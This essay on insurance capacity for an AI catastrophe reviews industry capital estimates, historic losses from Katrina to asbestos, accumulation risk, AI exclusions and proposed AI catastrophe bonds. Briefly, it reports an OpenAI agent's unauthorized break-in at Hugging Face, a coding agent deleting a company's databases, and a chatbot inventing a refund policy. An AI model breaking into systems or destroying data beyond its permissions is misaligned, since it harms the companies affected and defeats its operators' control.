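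How a loss is spread matters much less for comparisons with civilization-scale harm than it does to insurers and their customers. However a loss is spread, it can reach at most insurers' full $1.21 trillion of equity. That is 2.8 times the $430 billion that a $600 billion catastrophe reaches, a difference of less than half an order of magnitude.

### Why the estimates may be wrong

The estimates are too low because they use net losses, meaning what insurers owe after subtracting the claims they pass to reinsurers and adding those they take on from other insurers. A $100 billion catastrophe in the tables costs the insurers in the sample $100 billion after reinsurance, so the total insured loss could be larger, with reinsurers paying the difference. This assumes that reinsurers stay solvent and that losses stay within the limits of their contracts. A catastrophe big enough to exceed those limits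 would leave insurers with a larger share of the losses than in the years the data cover.

The other problems mostly make the estimates too high. Dionne and Desjardins acknowledge that the normal distribution understates the probability of extreme losses, and that using it may have led them to overestimate capacity. They kept it to make their results comparable with those of Cummins and colleagues.

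The correlations also come from ten years of ordinary experience, so they measure how an insurer's claims tend to move with the industry's when the cause is a mixture of storms, accidents, lawsuits and inflation. A single earthquake could spread losses among insurers quite differently. Nobody has data on how claims would be spread in a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, such as a large one caused by AI. A software failure that hit customers of every insurer might spread losses more evenly than an earthquake and so reach more capital, but it would reach less if a few specialist insurers had sold most of the cover.

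GAO raised a similar objection to the original study by Cummins and colleagues. Most catastrophes that insurers and modelling firms consider strike one or a few states, where only some insurers do business. The study also counted the capital of companies that sell only liability insurance, which a hurricane would hardly affect. Both choices could make the industry look more able to pay than it is.

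GAO tried to measure the effect of geography using a modelling firm's estimates, for each of ten states, of the insured loss that had a 1 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. It assumed that each insurer would pay a share of that loss equal to its share of the state's premiums. For Florida the loss was $42.8 billion, or 10 percent of the $427 billion in capital that US property and casualty insurers reported for 1998. But 45 percent of the insurers in Florida, with 62 percent of the market, would have faced claims of more than 20 percent of their own capital. A loss of that size could lead A.M. Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, to review a company's rating.

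These figures exclude reinsurance, which would have reduced many of the losses. But they also assume that each insurer's losses are proportional to its market share. This is optimistic, because a hurricane hits some neighbourhoods and misses others, so one company can lose far more than its share.

Many insurers can fail even when the industry pays most of the claims. Cummins and colleagues estimated that the industry could have paid at least 92.8 percent of claims from a $100 billion catastrophe in 1997. According to GAO's account of the study, 136 companies would have become insolvent if each had to rely on its own capital, or 30 groups if related companies supported each other. Even insurers that survive may stop selling policies in the affected area, as several did after Hurricane Andrew in 1992.

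GAO also reviewed a 1999 study by the catastrophe modeler Risk Management Solutions and the consulting firm Oliver Wyman. The study found that insurers devoted a third of their capital to catastrophe risk, which was more than enough for the industry on average, and that investments were a larger risk to insurers than catastrophes. GAO calculated that after-tax capital gains accounted for almost 78 percent of the growth in insurers' capital since 1995, and warned that a fall in share prices could reverse it.

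The response function holds capital fixed at its reported level, so it leaves out potentially large investment losses in the same event. The equity of US property and casualty insurers fell by about 10 percent in 2008, during the financial crisis. A similar fall in 2023 would have removed about $120 billion before insurers paid any catastrophe claims.

### Canada's tipping point

Scenario exercises can include some of what the formula leaves out, such as the effect of one insurer's failure on others. In Canada, the Property and Casualty Insurance Compensation Corporation (PACICC) compensates customers of failed insurers, much like a US guaranty fund.

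Since 2013, PACICC has modelled the largest catastrophe this system could handle. Its 2021 study found that insurers could cover a loss of up to $30 billion without undue strain (Gambrill, 2021). All amounts in this part are in Canadian dollars. If a British Columbia earthquake cost insurers $30 billion, one insurer would fail. At $35 billion, 13 would fail, and PACICC would have to collect $6.7 billion from the rest.

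Canada has more than 200 private insurers, according to *How Big is Too Big?* (Kelly, 2021), so 13 failures would be a small fraction of the total. The danger is that some failures would cause others. Assuris' *Canada at the Tipping Point* explains that PACICC's charge to the remaining insurers would have to cover the failed insurers' earthquake claims, their other outstanding claims, and refunds to customers for the unused part of their premiums. Some of the remaining insurers, having just paid their own earthquake claims, would fail because of this charge. Seven of the 13 failures at $35 billion would happen this way.

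The number of people affected rises much faster than the loss. About 1.9 million Canadians would have a policy with a failed insurer after a $35 billion loss, and more than 10 million after a $45 billion loss.

The response function does not include these secondary failures, because it calculates each insurer's payment separately. In the United States, yearly limits on what guaranty funds can charge insurers would slow the spread of losses from one insurer to the next.

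The tipping point depends heavily on reinsurance. The loss that insurers could handle without undue strain rose by $10 billion between the 2013 and 2021 studies, largely because their reinsurance cover grew from $17.6 billion in 2013 to almost $30 billion in 2019. PACICC also considered letting damaged insurers stay open and use new premiums to pay old claims. Its chief executive, Alister Campbell, said this would not work after a $35 billion loss because too many insurers would owe far more than their capital and reinsurance could cover.

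A second event can bring insurers much closer to their limit. Campbell's *2025 federal budget promises to move the needle on quake backstop* (Canadian Underwriter, 2025) describes a scenario in which a magnitude 9.0 earthquake causes about $40 billion of damage, of which insurance covers $20 billion. The insured loss is well within the $30 billion that PACICC considered manageable, and only three small regional insurers fail. Six months later, a magnitude 6.8 aftershock strikes between Nanaimo and Vancouver.

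In a PACICC simulation of such an aftershock, described in Canadian Underwriter's *Risk of insurers failing increases following earthquake aftershocks* (2025), PACICC had to charge the surviving insurers a further $1.2 billion. This pushed some of them, including companies that sold no policies in British Columbia, below 100 percent on the Canadian test of insurers' capital. PACICC's board then used a "circuit breaker", a rule that lets it refuse a payment that would endanger the rest of the industry. The rule protects the surviving insurers' capital, but the failed insurers' customers do not receive the money.

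An earthquake large enough to cause these problems is a real possibility. Azimi and Friend-Johnston (2026), in *IBC outlines industry proposal for a national earthquake solution*, put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more off Canada's Pacific coast at about 30 percent in the next 50 years, or roughly 0.7 percent a year. Both work for the Insurance Bureau of Canada, a trade group that wants government support for earthquake insurance. The Peak's *Canadian insurers gets ready for the big one* reports the bureau's estimate that a magnitude 9.0 earthquake could cost insurners $52.6 billion, about 50 percent more than the tipping point.

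### The London market's rehearsal

Hiscox's *London Market looks ahead* describes an exercise the insurer led in late 2016. Insurers in the London market, which specializes in large and unusual risks, rehearsed their response to two disasters in two weeks. In the scenario's first week, a cyberattack shut down electricity in 15 US states and cost insurers $45 billion, while share prices around the world fell by 16 percent. In the second, a hurricane struck Miami and cost between $125 billion and $175 billion. Reinsurers defaulted on 10 percent of what they owed for the hurricane and were late in paying another 10 percent.

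Total insured losses were about US$200 billion. The nine insurers and reinsurers that tested their finances had about $10 billion of this, or 5 percent. One company's losses came to 30 percent of its capital, and another's came to 120 percent. The organizers assigned losses according to each company's exposure to catastrophes, so the range partly reflects the design, and they warned that real losses could vary more. If the nine had met Borch's condition and held capital in proportion to their shares of the risk, each would have lost the same percentage of its capital.

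All nine companies expected to stay in business. They planned to raise new capital worth more than half their starting capital, either from their parent companies or by selling shares and bonds. Only two had enough cash and easily sold assets to cover the first six months of payments. The others would have had to borrow, raise money or sell assets that are hard to sell quickly.

Chris Moulder of the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British insurers, questioned these plans. The companies learned the approximate total loss early in the exercise, whereas in a real disaster they might not know it for a long time. They expected reinsurers to pay readily. They also relied on parent companies that the same events might have damaged, and on outside investors whom other insurers would be asking for money at the same time. The company that lost 120 percent of its capital could pay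 its claims in full only if somebody with no obligation to help gave it money.

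## The largest losses insurers have paid

The worst catastrophes in these models and exercises are larger than any that insurers have paid for. The most expensive for insurers so far is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. *Hurricane Katrina*, an article by Swiss Re, one of the largest reinsurers, puts the insured loss at $105 billion in 2024 prices, about half the total in the London market's rehearsal.

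The table compares Katrina with five other large losses. The insured loss is the part of the damage that insurers pay for, and the economic loss is the total damage.

| Event | Year | Insured loss at the time ($ billion) | Insured loss in 2025 prices ($ billion) | Economic loss at the time ($ billion) | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina | 2005 | 62 | 108 | about 125 | 50% |
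| Hurricane Ian | 2022 | about 60 | 66 | about 100 | 60% |
| Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami | 2011 | 40 | 57 | over 200 | under 20% |
| COVID-19 | 2020–21 | 44 | 52 | 16,000 (US only) | under 0.3% |
| Los Angeles wildfires | 2025 | 40 | 40 | 53 | 75% |
| Attacks of 11 September | 2001 | 19 | 34 | no standard figure | |

Losses in 2025 prices are adjusted for US consumer price inflation, as Swiss Re does for old losses. The insured loss from the wildfires comes from Swiss Re's *Natural catastrophes in 2025* (2026), and the economic loss from Munich Re, another large reinsurer. The original figures for Katrina and Tōhoku come from Market Realist's *A Closer Look at the Costliest Catastrophes* (2015). The insured loss for COVID-19 is an estimate by the broker Howden, reported in Insurance Journal (2022), and the economic loss is Trout's figure for the United States. The figures for Ian are rounded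 estimates from soon after the storm. Artemis, a trade publication, ranks Ian second only to Katrina among hurricanes. Estimates of the economic cost of 11 September vary widely, depending on how much of the later fall in business is attributed to the attacks.

Estimates of insured losses also depend on what they count. The $19 billion for 11 September is based on a Swiss Re figure of just under $21 billion in 2005 prices (Claims Journal, 2005), which covers property damage and business interruption. Howden ranks the attacks above COVID-19, so it must put them at more than $44 billion, probably because it includes life insurance and liability claims. For Katrina, Swiss Re expected $45 billion in December 2005, well below the later figures. Some of those later figures may include payments by the federal flood insurance programme, which are not a cost to private insurers. All of these differences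 are smaller than half an order of magnitude.

Hübner (2026), in *Münchener Rück*, reports that the 2026 season's tropical cyclones had cost insurers about $6.5 billion by the end of November, so no hurricane or typhoon from that year belongs in the table. Munich Re attributes the low total to El Niño and a good deal of luck.

### Hurricane Andrew: who paid, and how fast

Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992 and caused $26 billion of damage, of which insurance covered $15.5 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007). The 790,000 claims averaged just under $20,000. US property and casualty insurers had reported $177 billion of capital in 1990, according to GAO. The insured loss equaled about 9 percent of that, but the claims fell heavily on a few companies.

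State Farm Fire & Casualty, the country's largest home insurer, owed $4 billion, about a quarter of the total. Fortune (1997) reported that this made it insolvent and that its parent, a car insurer, put in emergency capital. Its customers were lucky that the parent had the money and chose to use it.

Smaller insurers had nobody to rescue them. By early December, six had gone bankrupt, leaving 18,000 claims to Florida's guaranty fund, according to the Associated Press' *Insurance Safety Net in Florida Needs Infusion* (1992). A seventh, Nova Southern, failed on 7 December and left 9,300 policyholders without an insurer. The fund, which had covered the losses of failed insurers for 21 years, ran out of money. One customer of a failed company needed $40,000 of repairs and could not pay contractors to start work.

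The fund had paid $142 million by then and was still paying about $1 million a day, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Florida's Insurance Net Needs Help After Storm*. It was using money reserved for other kinds of insurance and covered only living expenses and hardship cases. It was $500 million short. Florida's legislature therefore let cities and counties borrow that amount by selling tax-free bonds, as PropertyCasualty360 (2012) recounts.

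Fortune counted twelve failed insurers and $400 million in unpaid claims, while an association of guaranty funds counted nearly 25,000 claims worth $500 million. By either count, failed insurers left only about 3 percent of the insured loss unpaid. But four months after the storm, many of their customers were still waiting for money to rebuild.

### How capital returned after Andrew

After Hurricane Andrew, reinsurance against catastrophes "essentially evaporated worldwide," according to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine. Insurers wanted more of it just as reinsurers were offering less, and some insurers bid prices up by as much as 100 percent. The higher prices attracted investors, and by the spring of 1993 eight new reinsurers had opened in Bermuda with $4 billion of capital. RG Magazines' *This time the Sunshine State's issues are man-made* puts the amount they eventually raised at $4.8 billion,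 between a quarter and a third of the insured loss from Andrew.

Investors put in the new capital to earn future premiums, and it backed contracts for later storms rather than paying claims from Andrew. They had money to invest because a hurricane in Florida had done little damage to wealth elsewhere. Three of the eight companies were still independent a decade later, according to PropertyCasualty360's *1993 Bermuda Cat Reinsurers Celebrate 1st Decade* (2003), and the other five had been taken over rather than ruined.

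Homeowners in Florida had more trouble finding cover because many of the surviving insurers cut back. The state's insurance commissioner let a last-resort insurer that had been set up for businesses cover homes as well. Its successor grew so quickly that people doubted it could pay for another hurricane. In 1993, the state created the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund to provide some of the reinsurance that private companies would not.

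### 11 September and the withdrawal of terrorism cover

Before 2001, most US commercial insurance covered terrorism without charging for it separately, because insurers thought a very large attack was unlikely. The attacks of 11 September led to simultaneous claims for buildings, lost business, injured workers, deaths and the airlines' liability. Insurance policies commonly exclude acts of war, but insurers generally did not use that exclusion. The $19 billion in the table was more than half of insurers' property and business interruption losses from catastrophes worldwide that year, which Swiss Re (2002) put at $34.4 billion.

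Insurers paid for the attacks but did not want to cover future ones on the same terms. Reinsurance contracts usually last a year, and many renew on 1 January. At the start of 2002, reinsurers excluded terrorism from most of the contracts they renewed. Primary insurers would then have had to bear the whole risk themselves, so they asked state regulators to let them exclude it too, and most states agreed. The law still required insurance for injuries at work to cover terrorism.

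Insurers had lost some capital, but they also had no good way to price terrorism cover. Records of past attacks gave them little help in estimating how often people would try to destroy a skyscraper, or whether they would attack several on the same day. Swiss Re said insurers were reassessing whether terrorism was insurable at all, and were offering special terrorism policies with government involvement. In November 2002, Congress created a programme to share terrorism losses with insurers.

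The amount insurers paid for a disaster is a poor guide to what they would pay if it happened again. If terrorists had repeated the September 11 attacks in the middle of 2002, insurers would have paid for much less of the loss, even though they still had most of their capital. Insurers also cut cover after COVID-19, excluding it from many policies. Cover can shrink more gradually too. According to Swiss Re, about 30 percent of California's residential policies covered earthquakes when the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles in 1994, but only 12 percent did in 2024.

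### Asbestos, a loss paid over decades

Asbestos, a fireproofing material that causes lung disease and cancer, led to the largest liability loss in US insurance history. People often fall ill decades after breathing in the fibres. They then sue the companies responsible, which claim on liability policies they bought long ago. Insurers sold many of those policies without charging for the risk, and they cannot go back and raise the premiums.

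Insurers took a long time to find out how much they owed for asbestos claims. A.M. Best's estimate of the eventual cost to US property and casualty insurers rose from $40 billion in 1997 to $65 billion in 2001 (Insurance Journal, *A.M. Best Foresees Asbestos, Environmental Losses*, 2001), $85 billion in 2012 (Claims Journal, *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B*, 2012) and $100 billion in 2016. Better medical treatment and changing tactics in lawsuits were two of the reasons for the 2016 increase (Insurance Journal, 2016). AM Best kept the estimate at $100 billion in December 2025. These figures are net of reinsurance, so the total cost to insurers worldwide could be higher.

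Asbestos losses of $100 billion are close to the cost of Katrina, but insurers have absorbed them much more easily because they pay them over many years. In 2016, they were paying about $2.5 billion a year, which would be 0.2 percent of the equity that US property and casualty insurers had in 2023, and they could set money aside from each year's earnings to cover it. AM Best calculates that insurers have paid or reserved for 97 percent of their asbestos and environmental losses, leaving about $3 billion of asbestos losses unfunded. Intelligent Insurer reports that the reserves would last about eight more years at the current rate of payment.

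If all the claims had arrived in 1997, insurers would have owed two and a half times what A.M. Best expected, with no time to earn the difference. The burden would also have been uneven. Thirty insurance groups made 96 percent of the asbestos and environmental payments in 2024.

### Why the record says little about much larger losses

The insured loss measures what insurers had agreed to pay, which can be a small part of the harm. Swiss Re estimates that insurance covered 49 percent of the world's losses from natural catastrophes in 2025, the highest share it has recorded, largely because so much of the damage was in the United States. The average over the past decade was just over 40 percent, and in emerging economies 80 to 90 percent of losses are usually uninsured. Even in rich countries, some dangers are mostly uninsured. Californians own $4.6 trillion of residential property without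 earthquake cover.

Exclusions reduce the insured part further. Standard home insurance in the United States covers wind but not flooding, and after Katrina there were many lawsuits over whether wind or flooding had destroyed a house. Insurers later made the wording of their policies clearer.

Insured losses can be only weakly related to harm. Insurers worldwide paid about half as much for COVID-19 as for Katrina, after inflation, but the pandemic's $16 trillion cost to the United States was about 70 times Katrina's economic loss, which Swiss Re puts at over $225 billion in 2024 prices. That ratio exaggerates the difference in harm, because roughly half of the $16 trillion is the value of lost lives and health, which estimates for natural disasters leave out. Lost output alone was still more than 30 times Katrina's economic loss.

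Early in the pandemic, industry specialists predicted insured losses of more than $100 billion. Howden later called this improbable, because insurers had sold only a limited amount of cover for cancelled events and for businesses that governments ordered to close. Once claims had used up those policies, a longer or deadlier pandemic would have added little to what insurers owed under them. In June 2021, Reinsurance News' *COVID-19 insurer & reinsurer loss reports* tallied $37.4 billion in losses disclosed by individual companies, not far below Howden's total.

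The losses that insurers did pay were also small compared with their capital. Aon estimates reinsurance capital at $800 billion for mid-2026, and Gallagher Re estimates it at $648 billion for the end of 2025. A loss the size of Katrina's, $108 billion in 2025 prices, would be 13.5 percent of Aon's figure or about 17 percent of Gallagher Re's. Reinsurers would lose less than these percentages, because primary insurers would pay a large part of the loss.

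| Insured loss | Amount ($ billion) | Share of reinsurance capital (Aon) | Share of all insurers' capital (about $5 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina | 108 | 14% | 2% |
| Ten times Katrina | 1,080 | 135% | 22% |
| A hundred times Katrina | 10,800 | 1,350% | 216% |

A parent company, bond buyers and new investors, who had not borne the damage themselves, all supplied money after Hurricane Andrew. An insured loss ten times the size of Katrina's would exceed all the capital of reinsurers, and many of those who might replace that capital would have losses of their own. A loss a hundred times the size of Katrina's would exceed all the capital of insurers.

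Past losses are also very weak evidence of how likely such events are. Swiss Re's records begin in 1970, and Katrina is the only loss of its size in those 56 years. Suppose that losses above a size x occur with a frequency proportional to x^(−α). If α is 1, a loss ten times Katrina's is ten times as rare and would happen about once in 560 years. If α is 2, it is a hundred times as rare and would happen about once in 5,600 years. For a loss a hundred times Katrina's, the estimates are once in 5,600 years and 560,000 years. A handful of large losses are too few to determine α, and the pattern may not continue beyond the largest loss so far.

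## What insurers cover and exclude for AI

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up where Trout works, estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion of direct damage, close to what Katrina cost insurers (PYMNTS, *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, 2026). Going by Desjardins and Dionne's results for 2023, US property and casualty insurers could pay almost all of a loss that size, but only if their policies covered it. Many insurers are seeking the right to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, and the special policies they sell for it usually pay no more than $50 million per customer.

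### How one failure becomes thousands of claims

Insurers worry more about one AI failure that causes many claims at once than about a single large claim. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He said they could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes losses at 1,000 or 10,000 of its customers. Insurers call this build-up of exposure to a single cause accumulation.

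Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies to businesses that use AI, and each business has a 1 percent chance of a $1 million claim in any year. Their failures are independent if they use unrelated systems, but if they all use the same model, a fault in it might lead to claims from all of them or none. The table compares the two cases. The last row assumes customers pay for expected claims plus a 10 percent return on the insurer's capital.

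| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Usual result | About 100 claims | No claims |
| Standard deviation | $10 million | $995 million |
| Claims in a one-in-200 year | $126 million | $10 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $26 million | $9.9 billion |
| Price per policy | $10,260 | $109,000 |

In the second case, a business would have to pay $109,000 a year to insure against a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million, and few would buy at that price. Selling more policies would not help, because doubling the number of customers would double the loss.

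Real AI risks lie somewhere between these extremes, but even a weak link between customers matters. For n policies, each with standard deviation σ and with correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation of total claims is

σ × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ))

In the example, a correlation of just 0.01 raises it from $10 million to $100 million.

A one-in-200 standard such as Solvency II's can also miss this kind of risk. If the chance of the shared failure were 0.4 percent a year instead of 1 percent, an insurer with no other business would need no capital for it under that standard, though it could still lose $10 billion.

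The US insurance industry could easily pay a $10 billion loss, which is less than 1 percent of its equity. Insurers would normally spread such a loss through reinsurance. But if many insurers' customers all use the same AI model, a reinsurer that covers those insurers takes on the same risk from each of them.

Ordinary software has already failed in this way. Trout estimates that major IT disruptions such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which began with a faulty update to security software, cost tens of billions of dollars worldwide.

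### Why insurers find AI hard to price

Accumulation is one of three reasons that generative AI fails a standard test of insurability, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The test has nine criteria, which Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, applied them to AI in 2025 and judged that the maximum possible loss was too large, because one faulty model could affect so many customers.

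Customers also know much more than their insurers about how they use AI. An insurer that cannot tell careful users from careless ones has to charge them similar prices, which makes the policy most attractive to the careless ones.

The third failure concerns the record of past losses. CSIS is inconsistent about whether the problem is the frequency of losses or their average size, but its examples are about size. They range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot invented a refund policy to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS attributes these losses to the same kind of failure, an AI system confidently producing false content, but the copyright case was about Anthropic's use of pirated books to train its models. An insurer could reasonably price the two risks separately.

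CSIS reports that the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider concerns that AI is hard to insure exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a special market will probably develop, as it did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature. CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to check AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the CSIS research.

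To estimate its exposure, an insurer needs a list of what could go wrong. In *AI Catastrophe Risk*, Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum divide AI events into six classes. They work for CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers and would benefit if insurers decided they needed new ones for AI.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | The way a company builds or uses AI breaks the law | Anthropic's copyright settlement |
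| Output generation failure | AI gives bad information to a person, who acts on it | Invented citations in a Deloitte report for Australia's government |
| Automated decision failure | AI makes a bad decision and carries it out | An OpenAI agent's break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| AI physical perils | A bad decision causes injury or damage | A fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which led to a $243 million verdict |
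| Adversarial exploitation | Attackers use AI, or trick it | A $25.6 million fraud at the engineering firm Arup, using deepfakes of colleagues |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | A model, or something it relies on, fails or becomes unavailable | The withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, under US government pressure |

Losses could accumulate most in the last class, since everyone who uses a model could lose access to it at once. Malicious software that uses AI to spread could also affect many companies. But most of the examples are losses at a single company, and Laux and colleagues do not estimate what a catastrophe in any class would cost. They also note that an insurer can scan a company's systems from outside and find that it uses Claude, Anthropic's model, but cannot easily learn how the company uses it. This matters because using it to draft emails is much less risky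 than letting it approve payments.

### Excluding AI from ordinary policies

Most businesses that use AI have not bought insurance specifically for it. They rely on general policies that cover AI only because nothing in them excludes it, which insurers call "silent" cover. According to a report by AIUC, which sells AI-specific policies, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI is silent. PYMNTS reports that some people in the industry consider warnings about silent cover overblown and part of a campaign to sell new AI policies.

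In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard corporate liability policies. Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because the person suing it claimed that AI was involved, even if it wasn't. AIG said it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion and wanted the option of using it later, according to AI Central.

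Other insurers can use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts policy language for much of the US market. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* and *The AI Exclusion Wave* describe three exclusions for generative AI that ISO introduced in January 2026. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so the policy could still pay if a chatbot's bad advice started a fire. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and finished work.

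By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests, according to a report by The Information cited by CSIS. More exclusions may follow, since ISO confirmed in July that it was working on wording for AI agents.

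Less cover has disappeared so far than these numbers suggest, because an insurer that files an exclusion does not have to use it. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout to date as limited. *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, points out that the ISO wording is optional and that many traditional policies may still cover AI losses. An exclusion with a very broad definition of AI may also be hard to enforce, because courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer.

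Leading cyber insurers now state that they cover attacks that use AI. But a company with $5 million of cyber cover might have only $500,000 of it for AI claims, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Some insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers, the case that matters most for a catastrophe. Cyber policies are also usually designed for losses caused by an intruder, so a typical one might not have paid when a coding agent with valid credentials deleted the databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds in April 2026.

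For now, silent cover probably gives victims of a large AI accident their best access to insurers' capital, but insurers would dispute many of the claims and can remove the cover when policies are renewed. If they withdrew cover after an AI catastrophe, as they did after the attacks of 11 September, victims of a second catastrophe would receive much less than victims of the first.

### Policies written for AI

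Some insurers do sell policies specifically for AI. The largest limits are very small compared with the industry's capital.

| Insurer | Most it will pay per customer | What the policy covers |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | $50 million | Errors by AI models, such as accuracy below an agreed level |
| AIUC | $50 million | Failures of AI agents that meet its safety standard |
| Armilla | $25 million | Poor performance, false output and breaches of regulations |

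The policy limits come from CSIS and Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Covering AIUC's $100 billion catastrophe scenario would take 2,000 policies of $50 million each, all paying in full. An insurer that understood accumulation, the risk of one event triggering many claims at once, would sell far fewer policies than that to customers who use the same AI model.

These policies can also exclude the most dangerous uses of AI. Bloomberg Law warns that some cover only a named model used for a stated purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. The black-box exclusion could apply to nearly every large AI model, since even developers have trouble explaining why a model gave a particular answer. AXA XL's AI cover is only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative AI models, not those that use outside services such as ChatGPT.

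Trout suggests that AI companies could instead form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. This would get around other insurers' reluctance, but the companies would have to provide most of the capital themselves, and a catastrophe that damaged the whole AI industry would weaken all of them.

### The cover that AI developers have

OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* describe. That cover is about 0.04 percent of Aon's estimate of reinsurance capital, though OpenAI may have bought more since. There appears to be no public figure for Anthropic's cover, but its copyright settlement alone was five times OpenAI's reported cover.

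George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurance seller Testudo, told Hindustan Times that the largest AI companies would like to buy billions of dollars of insurance and could afford it, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His business gives him a reason to stress the shortage. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in its stock market listing documents, saying that for a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have good legal reasons to disclose every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that such an incident is likely, though it is better evidence that Anthropic does not expect insurance to pay for one.

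Developers also use contracts to leave much of the risk with their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount that customer paid in the previous 12 months. A business that paid $200,000 and lost $10 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. The business would have to claim the rest from its own insurer, which may have excluded AI. People outside the contract could still sue OpenAI for harm.

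### A proposal for AI catastrophe bonds

Investors might take on AI risks that insurers refuse. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, as insurers do for hurricanes. Developers would pay investors a premium, and after an AI disaster the investors' principal would go towards compensation. Unlike with hurricane bonds, the premium would be lower for developers that scored well on an independent safety index.

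The proposal estimates the size of the market from what developers might be willing to pay. It assumes that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money each year, and would want four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so uncertain:

yearly premium = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the amount invested

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350–500 million of bonds. AI Frontiers suggests that the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years, especially if regulators made cover compulsory. At the same prices, developers would pay $300–700 million a year for that much cover. Even $5 billion would cover only half the cost of NotPetya, or a twentieth of AIUC's $100 billion catastrophe scenario.

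The 2 percent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If investors expected to lose 10 percent a year, the same formula would give a premium of 50 to 70 percent, and $50 million would support only $70–100 million of bonds.

No catastrophe bond for harm caused by AI seems to exist yet. Insurers are considering catastrophe bonds for AI data centres that could be worth up to $1 billion, but these would mainly cover natural disasters, according to Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*. They would protect the buildings and would not compensate people harmed by AI.

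### What should trigger payment

An AI catastrophe bond needs a trigger that investors and victims can verify. AI Frontiers considers three. The bond could pay when a court awards damages, which is accurate but slow. It could pay when a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission. Or it could pay when losses from AI across the industry pass a certain level. This third trigger would avoid arguments about which company was responsible, but somebody would still have to decide which losses AI had caused.

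The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it could be to choose a measurable event to trigger a bond's payout. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its models were responsible. A bond that paid for any unauthorized access might have paid in full, although the models stole nothing, according to CSIS. Investors would also have had to rely on OpenAI for much of the evidence, even though OpenAI, as the bond's sponsor, would have benefited from the payment.

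A court case can last longer than the bond. After the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. They settled in January 2024, long after a typical three-year bond would have ended. AI Frontiers suggests combining the triggers, so that a technical failure would lock up the money and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would stop investors from taking their money back before the case ended, but victims could still wait years for compensation.

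### Whether investors would buy the bonds

Investors usually price catastrophe bonds with models based on records of past disasters, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. AI Frontiers argues that higher premiums would compensate investors for the uncertainty, and that the first bonds could be small while methods for assessing AI companies improve. It also argues that if nobody bought the bonds, that would be a sign that the risk was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But a failed sale would be hard to interpret, because investors might also refuse if they had no idea how large the risk was.

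Insurers can sometimes price a risk with very little data. Trout notes that early nuclear insurers did this when they estimated about one serious accident per 400 years of a reactor's operation, which was the right order of magnitude. A US government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years.

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US Treasury produce some of the missing estimates by describing imaginary AI disasters and asking insurers what they would cost them. The Treasury already does this every year for a terrorist attack. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. Estimates for AI would help investors judge how much a disaster might cost, but investors would also need to know how likely it was.

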